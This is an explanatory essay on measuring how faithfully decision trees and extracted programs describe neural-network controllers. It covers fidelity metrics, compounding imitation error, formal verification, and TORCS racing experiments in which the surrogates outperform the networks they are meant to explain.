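- Outcome agreement is the share of paired drives that end the same way, for example with both cars still on the road or both off it.
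- Return agreement compares total reward, usually as the surrogate's return divided by the network's, so that 1 means equal returns.

Any of these measures can be high while another is low. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second for a minute, and the tree disagrees with the network only during the one second when the network brakes for a bend. Action fidelity on the network's drive is 590 out of 600, or 98.3%, but the tree's car leaves the road. Two cars can also have close trajectory agreement, staying within ten centimetres of each other for a whole lap, but differ in outcome because one clips a barrier. The pole-balancing tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* switches rapidly, yet its forces are close to the network's on identical recorded states.

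Return is the easiest of these measures to misread, because two controllers can earn the same reward by driving differently. For example, when a lorry is parked in the lane, the network might pass it on the left, through the oncoming lane, while the tree passes on the right, over the hard shoulder. If both lose two seconds and earn the same reward, the return ratio is 1. An engineer who relied on the tree would guard against a soft verge, although the network's manoeuvre is dangerous when there is oncoming traffic.

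Hussing and colleagues point out that retraining the same algorithm from a different random starting point can produce a network with a similar return but different behaviour, including different ways of failing. A match in return is therefore weak evidence that a tree copies a network. They also changed the training method to make separate runs behave alike, which reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude across 18 simulated control tasks while performance stayed competitive. They add that low disagreement needs to be paired with a second criterion, because an algorithm that always produced the same constant policy would have no disagreement between runs.

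Averages over many drives can also hide disagreement. If the network and the tree each crash in 10 of 100 paired drives, their crash rates are identical even if they never crash from the same start. In that case, outcome agreement is 80%, slightly below the 82% expected by chance from two unrelated controllers with those crash rates (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If each crashes only once, from different starts, agreement is 98% although the tree did not predict the network's only crash.

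Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, documents a case in which good action scores did not lead to success at the task. A neural network that controls a robot arm was compressed from 12 layers to 8. On 600 held-out recordings of other robots' work, the compressed student scored 0.996 of its teacher's accuracy at predicting the gripper, and its error in the direction of movement equalled the teacher's. Jia then had both put an aubergine in a basket in simulation. The teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts and the student in none. In the 24 attempts that Jia logged most closely, the student moved the object 18 times against the teacher's 20, grasped it 11 times against 20, and never got it to the basket.

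These offline scores compared each network with the recorded demonstrations and never compared the two networks directly. Two controllers can differ from a demonstrator by the same amount and still differ from each other. The case is still informative about μ. Success stayed at zero after more training on the original mix of data and after training on more recordings from the task's own domain. Success returned when Jia replaced half of the training stream with the teacher's own runs in the test environment. The student then succeeded in 18 of 36 held-out attempts and the teacher in 17.

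### A network that doesn't repeat itself

So far the network has returned one action per situation. Many networks instead return probabilities and draw an action from them, so a network may brake on one occasion and coast on another in the same situation. A surrogate can't be expected to match every draw.

The natural yardstick is how often the network would match itself. Say it brakes with probability 0.8 and coasts with probability 0.2. Two independent draws agree with probability

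Σ p(a|s)² = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Suppose the network brakes with 80% probability in a given situation. A tree that always brakes there matches a recorded draw 80% of the time, which is the best any fixed choice can do and is more often than two independent draws from the network match each other. For continuous actions with variance σ², the mean squared difference between two independent draws is 2σ², while a surrogate that returns the network's average action has a mean squared error (MSE) of only σ² against a draw. A surrogate with a raw score of 80%, or an MSE of σ², can therefore already be the best possible.

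Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, built such a yardstick for language-model agents that trade in a simulated stock market. The surrogate is a small neural network that imitates the agents' buy and sell decisions, and the record contains a single draw of each decision. The researchers replayed the language model about 20 times on each of 1,998 recorded decisions. They scored agreement as balanced accuracy, which averages the hit rate on buys with the hit rate on sells so that the commoner action doesn't dominate. With q(a) for the overall frequency of action a, the model's agreement with itself and the surrogate's agreement with the model are

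S = ½ · E[Σ p(a|s)² / q(a)]

A = ½ · E[p(π̂(s)|s) / q(π̂(s))]

and the ratio R = A / S expresses how close the surrogate comes to a second draw from the model.

The *resampling level* S depends on how much the researchers redraw. The language model writes an analysis of the market before it decides. When they kept the recorded analysis and redrew only the decision, S was 0.9368. When the model also wrote a fresh analysis each time, S fell to 0.7860. The surrogate reached 0.9098 with the recorded analysis (R = 97.1%) and 0.7252 when it had to generate its own (R = 92.3%). R compares that 0.7252 with the 0.7860 the model itself reaches under the same conditions, rather than with a perfect score of 1. However, R can make a weak surrogate look better than it is. A surrogate that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, but its R is 53.4% with the recorded analysis and 63.6%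 with a fresh one. R can also exceed 100%, as with the tree above. Niu and colleagues therefore report the plain accuracy alongside R.

A driving VLA that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path presents the same choice between keeping the recorded text and drawing new text. The resampling level, which is the network's agreement with itself, also has to be measured again on the modified road. Suppose the network brakes at a junction with probability 0.95 in clear weather and 0.6 in fog. Braking is the tree's best possible answer in both conditions, but the agreement of a tree that brakes there falls from 95% to 60%. The network's agreement with itself falls from 90.5% to 52%. The tree's lower agreement could be mistaken for a failure of the explanation, but it results from a change in the network's certainty, which the tree doesn't describe.

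### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Two studies, neither about driving, scored a simplified model on familiar data and then on a new kind of data. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues trained small language models, with only two layers in the main experiments, on strings of nested brackets. The strings had 20 bracket types and were nested up to 10 deep. The researchers tested whether the network could identify the right closing bracket. The test sets contained new strings with bracket patterns from training, strings with unseen patterns, and strings nested more deeply than any in training.

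The researchers then simplified the part of the network that determines which earlier brackets it attends to. In one version, they used 1,000 training strings to find the few directions along which the network's internal vectors vary most, and discarded the other directions. With as few as four directions left, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave a different answer. Someone relying on the simplified version to understand the original would have wrongly expected the original to fail on some of these patterns.

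Another simplification produced an error in the opposite direction. The researchers made the network attend to a single earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention, a change that doesn't depend on any data. The simplified version matched the original on every test set except the deeper strings, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Because one simplification did worse than the network and the other did better, adding a safety margin could not correct for the gap. The gap also appeared in larger models trained to continue Java code when they were tested on more deeply nested Java or on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It tended to be wider for predictions that need one feature used precisely, such as matching a bracket, than for predictions that many nearby clues support.

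These simplifications changed the inside of a network, whereas a driving surrogate copies a network's behaviour from outside. Unlike the inputs in a drive, the bracket strings did not depend on the network's answers, so unfamiliar inputs alone were enough to cause the gap.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, is closer to the engineer's procedure, because the surrogate is a separate model that imitates the network's outputs. The network predicts Californian house prices, and the surrogate is a linear formula. Eshbaugh trained on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then scored the surrogate against the network on that range and on the poorest and richest tenths. R² was about 0.65 in the middle and 0.289 in the low-income tail. Eshbaugh attributes the fall to the network being highly nonlinear in that tail. Some of the fall might come from the denominator of R², since R² also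 falls when the network's predictions vary less within a group. R² alone isn't enough to distinguish the two effects.

Fidelity was about 0.65 both on middle incomes and in the high-income tail, but the surrogate was less accurate than the network on middle incomes and more accurate on high ones. Its typical error against the true prices was 0.199 larger than the network's on middle incomes and 0.086 smaller on high incomes, where the network had become much worse at predicting prices. An engineer who checked only fidelity would have seen no sign that either model had become less accurate. In another of Eshbaugh's data sets, on medical insurance costs, the surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network but predicted the true costs less accurately (0.67) than a linear formula fitted directly to the data (0.78).

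### The same answer for different reasons

Two controllers that slow for the same bends may still be responding to different things, as in the chevron board example. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement for eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, to find out whether studying an open model can explain a closed one. None of these models was fitted to imitate another, so the results are about stand-ins in general, not fitted trees.

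The main test was a set of yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. For each question, the researchers recorded how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation of these values between two models. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, the text equivalent of a counterfactual edit to a driving scene, and recorded how much the preference shifted. *Attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation of those shifts between the two models.

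Over all pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Deleting single words instead of sentences gave 0.719 and 0.168, respectively. Across several sets of questions, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. Repeating the measurement gave an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 and a random shuffle gave 0.175, so measurement noise doesn't account for the difference.

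Part of the gap comes from pooling questions whose true answer is yes with questions whose true answer is no. Any two competent models lean towards the correct answer, and that alone produces a high correlation. Among the yes questions, the medians were 0.498 for prediction and 0.428 for attribution, and among the no questions they were 0.407 and 0.429. When the researchers kept only questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity. For driving, the parallel would be to compare steering separately in left-hand and right-hand bends, because any two lane keepers steer left on a left-hand bend, which would raise a correlation computed over the whole road.

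Another weakness of correlation as a measure of driving is that it ignores scale. A tree that always turns the wheel exactly half as far as the network has a squared correlation of 1 with it, but would run wide on every bend. The same tree scores 0.75 by the R² formula above if the steering averages zero.

In driving, attribution fidelity would compare how much each controller's action changes under the same edits to the scene. Removing the chevron boards from a bend might reduce the network's braking from 0.6 to 0.1 but leave the tree's at 0.6, because the tree has no input for boards. Straightening the road but keeping the boards would change only the tree's braking. Action fidelity on the unedited road could still be 100%.

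Cheng and colleagues describe another measure called fidelity. They remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important and record how much the controller's performance drops, with a larger drop counting as higher fidelity. This measure captures the controller's dependence on its inputs only through the effect on reward. For example, if a controller twitches the wheel whenever it passes a billboard but loses no reward, an explanation that correctly identifies the billboard scores close to zero.

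In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise the problem for stand-ins that researchers build to study how language models work internally. Two networks can produce the same output through different computations, so the stand-in may have mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack some that it has. They point out, for example, that finding no mechanism for deception in the stand-in doesn't show that the original has none. Similarly, a half-page tree with no test for chevron boards is no evidence that the network ignores them.

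## Why small differences grow on a changed road

If the half-page tree returns exactly the network's action in every state that the network visits on the wet road, the two cars make the same drive. This is true on any road, by induction, because paired drives start in the same state, and if two deterministic controllers without memory act alike in a state, both cars reach the same next state. If the tree matches the network only almost always, or only to within half a degree, the drives may differ, and how much a small difference matters depends on the road.

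To reproduce the network's drive on the modified road perfectly, a tree needs to match the network exactly only in the states the network visits there, and it could be badly wrong everywhere else. The engineer's dry-road recordings are evidence of this match only if the wet drive stays among the recorded states.

### One disagreement in a hundred decisions

Now suppose the tree chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating, and disagrees with the network in a fraction ε of the states the network visits on the wet road. Over a drive of T decisions, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most Tε. After the first disagreement, we can't say in general how far apart the cars will end up.

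To turn this into a bound, give each step a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 whenever a wheel is outside the lane. Two drives of T steps can differ in total cost by at most T, and they differ at all with probability at most Tε. The expected difference is therefore at most T × Tε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation can grow with the square of the drive's length in this way. With J for the expected total cost, Ross and colleagues give the bound as

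J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + T²ε.

This bound limits how much worse the surrogate tree can do than the network, but the engineer has the tree and wants to know how much worse the network can do. The bound holds for every cost between 0 and 1, so it also holds for one minus the cost. Substituting one minus the cost reverses the roles and gives J(π) ≤ J(π̂) + T²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 200, which is twenty seconds at ten decisions a second, T²ε is 400. A 200-step drive can have at most 200 steps outside the lane, so the bound gives no information. It becomes informative only when ε is below 1/T, here 0.005. To guarantee that the two controllers differ by at most ten steps outside the lane, the engineer would need ε = 0.00025, or one disagreement in 4,000 decisions.

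No proof can remove the squared term from the bound, because some tasks reach it. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a predictor learns to produce the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to work from its own earlier outputs. With an error rate of 1% and 200 items, their formula gives about 76 expected mistakes, compared with 2 if errors did not carry forward. Each error makes all later outputs wrong until another error cancels it. Errors usually build up less in lane keeping, since a car that drifts a little can steer back.

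DAgger, which collects training examples from the surrogate's own drives, has a better guarantee because it takes this ability to recover into account. Let ε now be the rate of disagreement in the states that the surrogate visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + uTε.

Their proof uses a series of mixed drivers. The surrogate drives for the first t steps and the network drives the rest, with t going from 0 to T. Raising t by one changes the controller at a single step. That matters only if the two disagree there, and then it adds at most u. If the network always recovers within five steps, u is 5 and the bound is 5 × 200 × 0.01 = 10, compared with 400 before.

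If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u is as large as T and DAgger's advantage disappears. Bastani and colleagues give the example of pole balancing, where a fallen pole forfeits all later reward. A car that leaves the road also loses all later reward. The value of u also depends on the road, because it measures how well the network recovers there. A moment of extra throttle in a bend might lose three steps of reward in the dry and the reward for the whole remaining drive in the wet. The engineer's ε comes from dry-road drives too, so both numbers in DAgger's guarantee change with the road.

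### How a gap between two cars grows

These bounds count disagreements, which doesn't work for steering because two steering angles can be nearly equal and still count as a disagreement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which the controller's output depends on one number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number. From n exact examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the output everywhere, but it is still expected to miss the exact output 100% of the time. Similarly, a surrogate that always steers within a hundredth of a degree of the network but never matches it exactly would have ε = 1 in the bounds above.

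For continuous actions, the bound has to use the size of each difference and the car's response to it. Let δₜ be the distance between the two cars' states at time t, and assume three things:

- In every state that the network visits, the surrogate's action is within ε of the network's.
- Changing the action by one unit changes the next state by at most B.
- If the surrogate drives two cars that are slightly apart, the gap after one step is at most L times the gap before it.

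In one step, the gap changes for two reasons. The network and the surrogate act differently in the network's state, which adds at most Bε. The surrogate's car also starts the step δₜ away from the network's car, and the step turns that into at most Lδₜ. Therefore

δₜ₊₁ ≤ Lδₜ + Bε.

Starting from no gap and applying this T times gives

δ_T ≤ Bε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

If L is below 1, the road and the surrogate together shrink old gaps, and the sum never exceeds Bε/(1 − L). If L is 1, it is TBε. If L is above 1, it grows exponentially. Here is the bound when each step adds at most a centimetre (Bε = 0.01 m):

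| L | Largest gap after 50 steps | Largest gap after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 1.05 | 2.1 m | 26 m |

A half-degree steering difference can therefore be harmless on one road and serious on another. A wet surface changes L and B because the car responds differently to the wheel. A sharper bend or a gust of wind takes the car into other states, where ε may be larger. Nightfall can raise ε directly, by changing the network's action but not the tree's in the same state.

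The third assumption fails for an ordinary tree because its action jumps at each threshold. Two cars a millimetre apart can receive different commands, so no finite L satisfies the assumption. The engineer can instead measure ε in the states the tree visits and take L from the loop containing the network, since most networks respond without jumps. The same recursion follows, but L then depends on the network, which is harder to analyse than the tree.

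Exponential growth in error can really occur and is not just an effect of a loose bound. Simchowitz and colleagues construct control problems in which the system settles down both on its own and under the expert's control. A learner that receives only recordings of the expert can closely match the expert's actions on them. But if its controller is smooth and deterministic, its error when it takes control can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows like 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a ceiling. In their simulation of such a system, a network trained by plain imitation eventually did worse than applying no control at all.

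Small differences grow because the recordings don't determine which of two systems the learner is controlling. Simchowitz and colleagues show that there are pairs of systems, each with a controller that is stable on that system and unstable on the other. An engineer with only dry-road recordings has a similar problem with a wet road. The theorem doesn't cover surrogates that aren't smooth, such as a tree with jumps, or an engineer who can compute the network's action in new states, as DAgger does. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's path.

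### A push on a wet road

A small worked example shows all of this with one number for the state. Let e be the car's offset from the lane centre and u the steering. In each step,

next e = 1.1e + b·u,

so an uncorrected offset grows by a tenth per step, as it might on a road that slopes down towards its edges. The number b measures how strongly steering moves the car. Let b be 1 on the dry road and 0.4 on the wet one.

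The network steers by u = −0.5e while the offset e is between −1 and 1. Beyond that range, its steering stays at 0.5 towards the centre. The surrogate is a one-line program that uses u = −0.5e everywhere. If the offset stays between −0.9 and 0.9 in the dry-road recordings, the surrogate matches the network at every recorded moment, so its fidelity is 100% and its mean squared error is zero.

Now a gust pushes the car out to e = 2.5, and each controller takes over from there.

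| Steps after the push | Dry, network | Dry, surrogate | Wet, network | Wet, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 0.90 | 2.61 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 0.32 | 2.73 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 2.89 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 1.08 |

On the dry road, both cars return to the centre after the gust, although the network's car takes longer. On the wet road, the surrogate's car still returns but the network's drifts outwards, so an engineer who trusted the one-line surrogate program would wrongly expect the network to recover.

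The network's car fails to recover because its steering is limited. When |e| is above 1, steering moves the car inwards by 0.5b per step while the slope moves it outwards by 0.1e. The two balance at e = 5b, which is 5 on the dry road and 2 on the wet road. The network recovers from any push below that point and from none above it. The surrogate recovers from every push as long as b is above 0.2. Nothing in the dry recordings indicates that the network has such a point.

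The failure requires both the wet road and the gust. If the car starts at e = 0.9 on the wet road and there is no gust, both controllers multiply the offset by 0.9 at every step. The offset stays in the region where the controllers agree, so by the induction argument the drives are identical. On the dry road with the gust, both cars recover, so comparing only outcomes would not reveal a difference there either.

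On the wet road, the surrogate's loop has L = 1.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9, and B is 0.4. Over the first eight steps, the largest difference in steering at the network's states is ε = 0.99, so the recursion gives a gap of at most 2.25. The actual gap is 3.07 − 1.08 = 1.99. The dry recordings give ε = 0, for which the recursion predicts no gap.

The road also affects the gap when ε stays the same. On the dry road, L is 0.6 and B is 1, so a steady difference ε leads to a gap of at most 2.5ε. On the wet road, the limit is 0.4ε/0.1 = 4ε. Weaker steering makes each difference add less to the gap, but it also makes existing gaps shrink more slowly, and here the second effect is larger.

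In this example, the engineer could find the problem without a wet road by computing the network's steering at e = 2.5, which is −0.5, and comparing it with the program's −1.25. This is easy with one variable, but for a network that takes camera images, the engineer would need a realistic image from every position the car might reach.

### What a proof about a tree covers

Trees are much easier to analyse than networks, so people may want to prove something about the tree and rely on it for the network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a formal proof covers every input in a stated region, whereas a test checks only one. Verification tools usually search for a counterexample. If they show that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

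Bastani and colleagues, who developed VIPER to obtain trees for this purpose, proved several properties of these trees. One tree, with 31 nodes, played a simplified version of Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. Within each region of positions and speeds, the tree's rules and the ball's motion are both linear, so the whole game can be written as a set of linear conditions. The researchers then used a solver to search for any starting point in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would not return there within a fixed number of steps. If there is none, the tree never loses, because each return puts the ball back in the upper half, where the same result applies.

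The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Testing had not revealed this fault, because the tree and the network had both played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a safer action for that region. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

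The network did not have the fault found in the tree, so the tree's failure was misleading about the network. Bastani and colleagues add that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. The later proof about the repaired tree did not show that the network was safe.

One proof for pole balancing covers a decision tree with three nodes. It shows that, under a linear approximation of the physics, the pole stays up for the first ten time steps from any start where all four measurements are within 0.05 of zero. Every such proof applies to one controller, one set of starting states and one model of the dynamics, so a proof for the dry road does not cover the wet one. Repeating the proof with wet-road dynamics may take only seconds if the tree is small and someone has a good model of the wet road.

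None of this is a problem if the tree itself will drive. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extract trees for teams of cooperating agents and score the trees' own performance, because they intend to deploy the trees instead of the original networks. A proof about a deployed tree applies directly to the system in use. The engineer in the wet-road case is deploying the network, so a proof about the tree needs one more step before it applies to the network.

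### Carrying a proof over to the network

That step bounds how much the tree and the network disagree in every state the network can reach on the modified road. Finding those states appears to require analysing the network first, which would be circular, but the engineer can avoid this by giving the tree a margin for error.

Suppose the engineer proves that the tree keeps the car on the road even if a disturbance changes its action by up to ε at every step. Let R be the set of all states the car can reach under this disturbed tree. If the engineer also proves that the network's action is within ε of the tree's in every state in R, then the network keeps the car on the road too. The car starts in R, and whenever it is in R, the network's action is one the disturbed tree could have taken, so the next state is also in R.

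In the wet-road example, with a disturbance of up to ε, the surrogate's offset after one step is at most 0.9 times the old offset plus 0.4ε. A car that starts within a distance E of the centre therefore stays within E as long as ε is at most E/4. For E above 1, the largest difference between the controllers within that distance is 0.5(E − 1). This is at most E/4 when E ≤ 2, so the proof carries over for every push up to 2, which is exactly the point beyond which the network fails to recover. The same calculation with the dry-road numbers gives 5, which also matches the network's actual limit.

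The approach runs into trouble at this step in larger problems. Farooq and Iqbal fitted trees to networks that steer drones, with 97.9% agreement, and passed the trees to PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in a system with finitely many states. They checked 18 properties over runs of 200 steps, and the trees satisfied 16, including all five safety properties. PRISM computed a collision probability of 0.3%, below the permitted 1%.

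To carry this over to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal use the argument that the drives are identical until the first disagreement. If the tree causes a collision with probability p̂, the network does so with probability at most

p̂ + Hε,

where H is the number of steps. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, Hε is 4.2, and no probability exceeds 1. Farooq and Iqbal call the bound vacuous themselves. For it to show that the network stays under the permitted 1%, ε would have to be at most 0.000035, or about one disagreement in 29,000 decisions. Even a test without a single disagreement would need about 86,000 independent decisions to establish that rate with 95% confidence. Their validation set had 20,000 decisions, and decisions from the same flight are not independent.

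They therefore tested the transfer by simulation, flying the original networks for 10,000 episodes with each of five random seeds.

| Property | Tree, computed by PRISM | Network, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep their minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures all targets in time | 43.8% | 48.2% |

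The safety figures differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the target-capture figures differ by 4.4. Farooq and Iqbal trace this to where the disagreements occur. About 68% happen when a drone has at least three neighbours in range, and only 7% when drones are close to colliding. This evidence is useful, but it comes from running the networks, not from the proof. Simulating 10,000 flights measures the networks' collision rate directly, and the tree adds an explanation of why the rate is low.

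The simulations also cover only the starting positions used in training, which were spread at random over the grid. Farooq and Iqbal state that the guarantees don't extend to drones that start in a cluster or next to the boundary. They suggest repeating the verification for new starting positions without fitting new trees, which would give correct results for the existing trees. However, the trees and networks disagree most when drones have many neighbours, as clustered drones do, so the 97.9% figure would probably overstate the agreement there, and the agreement would have to be measured again.

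### What equivalence checkers can handle

A proof that the tree and the network agree would replace this kind of simulation. An ordinary tree tests one measurement at a time, so each leaf covers a box of measurement values and returns a single constant c. If the network has the same inputs as the tree, then to prove that it stays within ε of the tree, it is enough to show for each leaf that the network's output stays between c − ε and c + ε throughout the box. This gives one standard verification question about the network per leaf, perhaps twenty for a half-page tree and about 1,800 for each of Farooq and Iqbal's trees.

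Network size is the main limit. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared a tree for the video game Pong with a network that also took seven measurements as input. At each of five points, they tried to find how far the inputs could move before the action changed. Checking the tree took under three seconds per point. Checking the network took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the points, and the tool timed out on the fifth after an hour. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that analyse a network as ordinary program code, and found that the best of them could handle networks of at most 64 to 512 neurons.

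Other verification tools work on the mathematical form of a network and can compare two computations. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether two similar inputs to the same network always give similar outputs. Their program, SABRE, compares two copies of the network, one for each input. It bounds the difference between each neuron's two values, layer by layer, until it reaches a bound on the difference in outputs.

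The bounds are cautious, so they sometimes allow a difference that cannot occur. When that happens, SABRE runs the suspicious pair of inputs through the real network to check whether the violation is real. If it isn't, SABRE splits the problem into two cases, one where a neuron's difference is positive and one where it is negative, and tries again on each. Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems from small aircraft collision-avoidance networks and from networks that classify handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. It solved more of them than the methods they compared it with. SABRE can still fail to reach an answer, because splitting on differences leaves some of the approximation in place.

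Fukuda and colleagues compare a network with itself, so every neuron in one copy has a partner in the other and their difference is meaningful at every layer. This makes the problem easier, but the advantage does not carry over to a tree, which has no neurons to pair with the network's. Checks on much larger models have the same limitation. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares versions of one model that are written in different software frameworks but meant to carry out the same computation, whereas a tree computes its action in a completely different way.

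The engineer can realistically prove that the network and the tree agree if the network is small and takes the same few measurements as the tree. A network that drives from a camera is usually far larger, and its inputs are pixels. The tree's leaf for "more than a metre from the centre, on a bend, at speed" then covers a huge number of images, with different light, puddles and roadside objects. Setting a minimum and maximum for each pixel cannot pick out exactly those images, so the engineer cannot state the question in a form that the proof tools accept.

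## A racing program and its network on tracks neither had seen

When a network is too large to verify formally, an engineer can still run the network and the surrogate on the changed road and compare the results. Verma and colleagues did this in 2018 with programs they extracted for the TORCS racing simulator. Their network had three layers of 600 nodes and several smaller layers, and they thought no verifier then available could handle it in a reasonable time. They ran the network and the program on race tracks that neither had driven in training, which directly tests whether a fitted program still matches its network on a different road.

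### Making the two controllers

TORCS supplies up to 89 sensor readings and accepts five controls. Verma and colleagues used only 29 readings and two controls, steering and acceleration, in a practice mode without race strategy such as pit stops. They trained the network with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), a trial-and-error method for continuous actions. The reward depended on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the centre line.

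They trained one network on a track called G-Track-1 and another on Aalborg, which is harder. NDPS then produced a program for each track. The acceleration program for Aalborg is the one that holds the engine near a fixed speed, and the steering program that goes with it is:

```
steering =  0.97 × (0 − TrackPos)
         +  0.05 × (sum of 0 − TrackPos over the last five readings)
         + 49.98 × (previous TrackPos − TrackPos)
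```

TrackPos is again the distance from the centre line. A car that stays 0.1 off centre gets a steering command of about 0.12 towards the centre. If it is also drifting outwards by 0.01 per reading, the last term adds another 0.50, so the program mainly resists sideways drift. It has no information about the road ahead, so it responds to a bend only once the car has started to move off line. If the two programs describe the network accurately, the network holds a steady engine speed and steers against drift. Nothing in that description is specific to Aalborg, so a reader would expect the network to manage other tracks too.

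### Four unseen tracks

Verma and colleagues tested the controllers on tracks "of comparable difficulty" to the training track. Those trained on G-Track-1 drove G-Track-2 and E-Road, and those trained on Aalborg drove Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen. Lap times are averages over a three-lap race, in minutes and seconds.

| Trained on | Driven on | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | G-Track-1 | 0:54.3 | 1:01.6 |
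| G-Track-1 | G-Track-2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.6 |
| G-Track-1 | E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.6 |
| Aalborg | Aalborg | 1:49.7 | 2:38.9 |
| Aalborg | Alpine-2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.7 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.8 |

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, reprint these figures and add that the crash distances are averages over three models, all of which crashed on every unseen track. Three models are too few to estimate a crash rate. If each network trained this way had a 60% chance of finishing a given track, all three would still crash on it about 6% of the time.

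The averages also don't show where the crashes happened. A lap of Ruudskogen is 3,274 m, so an average of 3,232 m could mean that all three networks crashed just before finishing the first lap, or that one crashed early and another on its second lap.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the program's skill transfers to unseen tracks, where it far outperforms the network. This is a good reason to choose the program as the car's controller, even though its laps are slower on the training tracks.

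The paper doesn't assess the program as a description of the network, so what follows is an inference from its table. An engineer who used the G-Track-1 program to predict whether the network could finish E-Road would see the program finish and expect the network to finish too, but the network crashes. The same prediction is wrong on all four unseen tracks. Because the program drives better than the network there, it makes the network look safer than it is.

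### Warning signs on the training track

Some results on the training track would have reassured the engineer. On G-Track-1, both controllers finished, and the program's average reward per time step was 97% of the network's (115.32 against 118.39). But on Aalborg, the program earned 77% of the network's reward, which should have raised doubts.

Steering was a clearer warning sign. On G-Track-1, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.60 for the network and 0.13 for the program, a larger ratio than on Aalborg. Verma and colleagues published video clips of both controllers and remarked that the network's steering on the training track is very irregular, while the program's is smooth. The program therefore fails to reproduce a conspicuous feature of the network's driving. The clips don't establish whether the irregular steering caused the crashes, since the network also drives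 faster.

Verma and colleagues also made two sensors randomly return null readings on the training tracks. They chose engine speed and track position because the programs depend on them. With a failure probability of 50%, the network crashed after 21 m on G-Track-1 and 71 m on Aalborg, while the programs drove 1,976 m and 1,477 m. This test resembles the feature-scrambling test for game-playing networks. The network's crashes are some evidence that the programs identify inputs that matter to the network. But losing those inputs affected the network far more than the programs, so the two probably use them differently. The network may also have crashed because null readings were unlike anything in its training, regardless of how it normally uses the sensors.

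### Twenty-five networks per track

The same research group ran a larger experiment for PROPEL, its 2019 method of refitting a program after a neural correction. For comparison, Verma and colleagues fitted an NDPS program and a VIPER tree to ordinary DDPG networks on each of five tracks, with 25 random seeds per track. They report each controller's median best lap time across seeds, counting a crash as an infinite time.

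| Training track | Network | NDPS program | VIPER tree | Seeds that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 s | 108.3 s | 83.6 s | 24% |
| E-Road | 89.7 s | 126.8 s | 87.5 s | 28% |
| Aalborg | 101.1 s | 163.3 s | 110.6 s | 40% |
| Ruudskogen | most crashed | most crashed | most crashed | 68% |
| Alpine-2 | most crashed | most crashed | most crashed | 92% |

On the first three tracks, the tree's lap time is within 10% of the network's, while the program is 37% to 62% slower, so the tree describes the network's pace much better.

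The crash column applies to all three controllers, because their crash rates are identical on every track. Equal rates don't show whether the same seeds crashed for each controller. If the same seeds did crash, the surrogates reproduced every one of the networks' failures on the training track. But the rates could also match on all five tracks, for both kinds of surrogate, if a seed whose network failed was automatically counted as a failure for its surrogates.

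Verma and colleagues then tested each controller on the tracks it had not trained on, which gave 20 combinations of training track and test track. The programs and trees came from PROPEL, which starts from a slow hand-written controller and does not imitate the DDPG networks. Because the controllers were trained separately, this test provides less evidence about explanations than the 2018 experiment. More than half of the seeds finished in 10 of the 20 combinations for PROPEL's programs, in 5 for its trees and in 2 for the networks.

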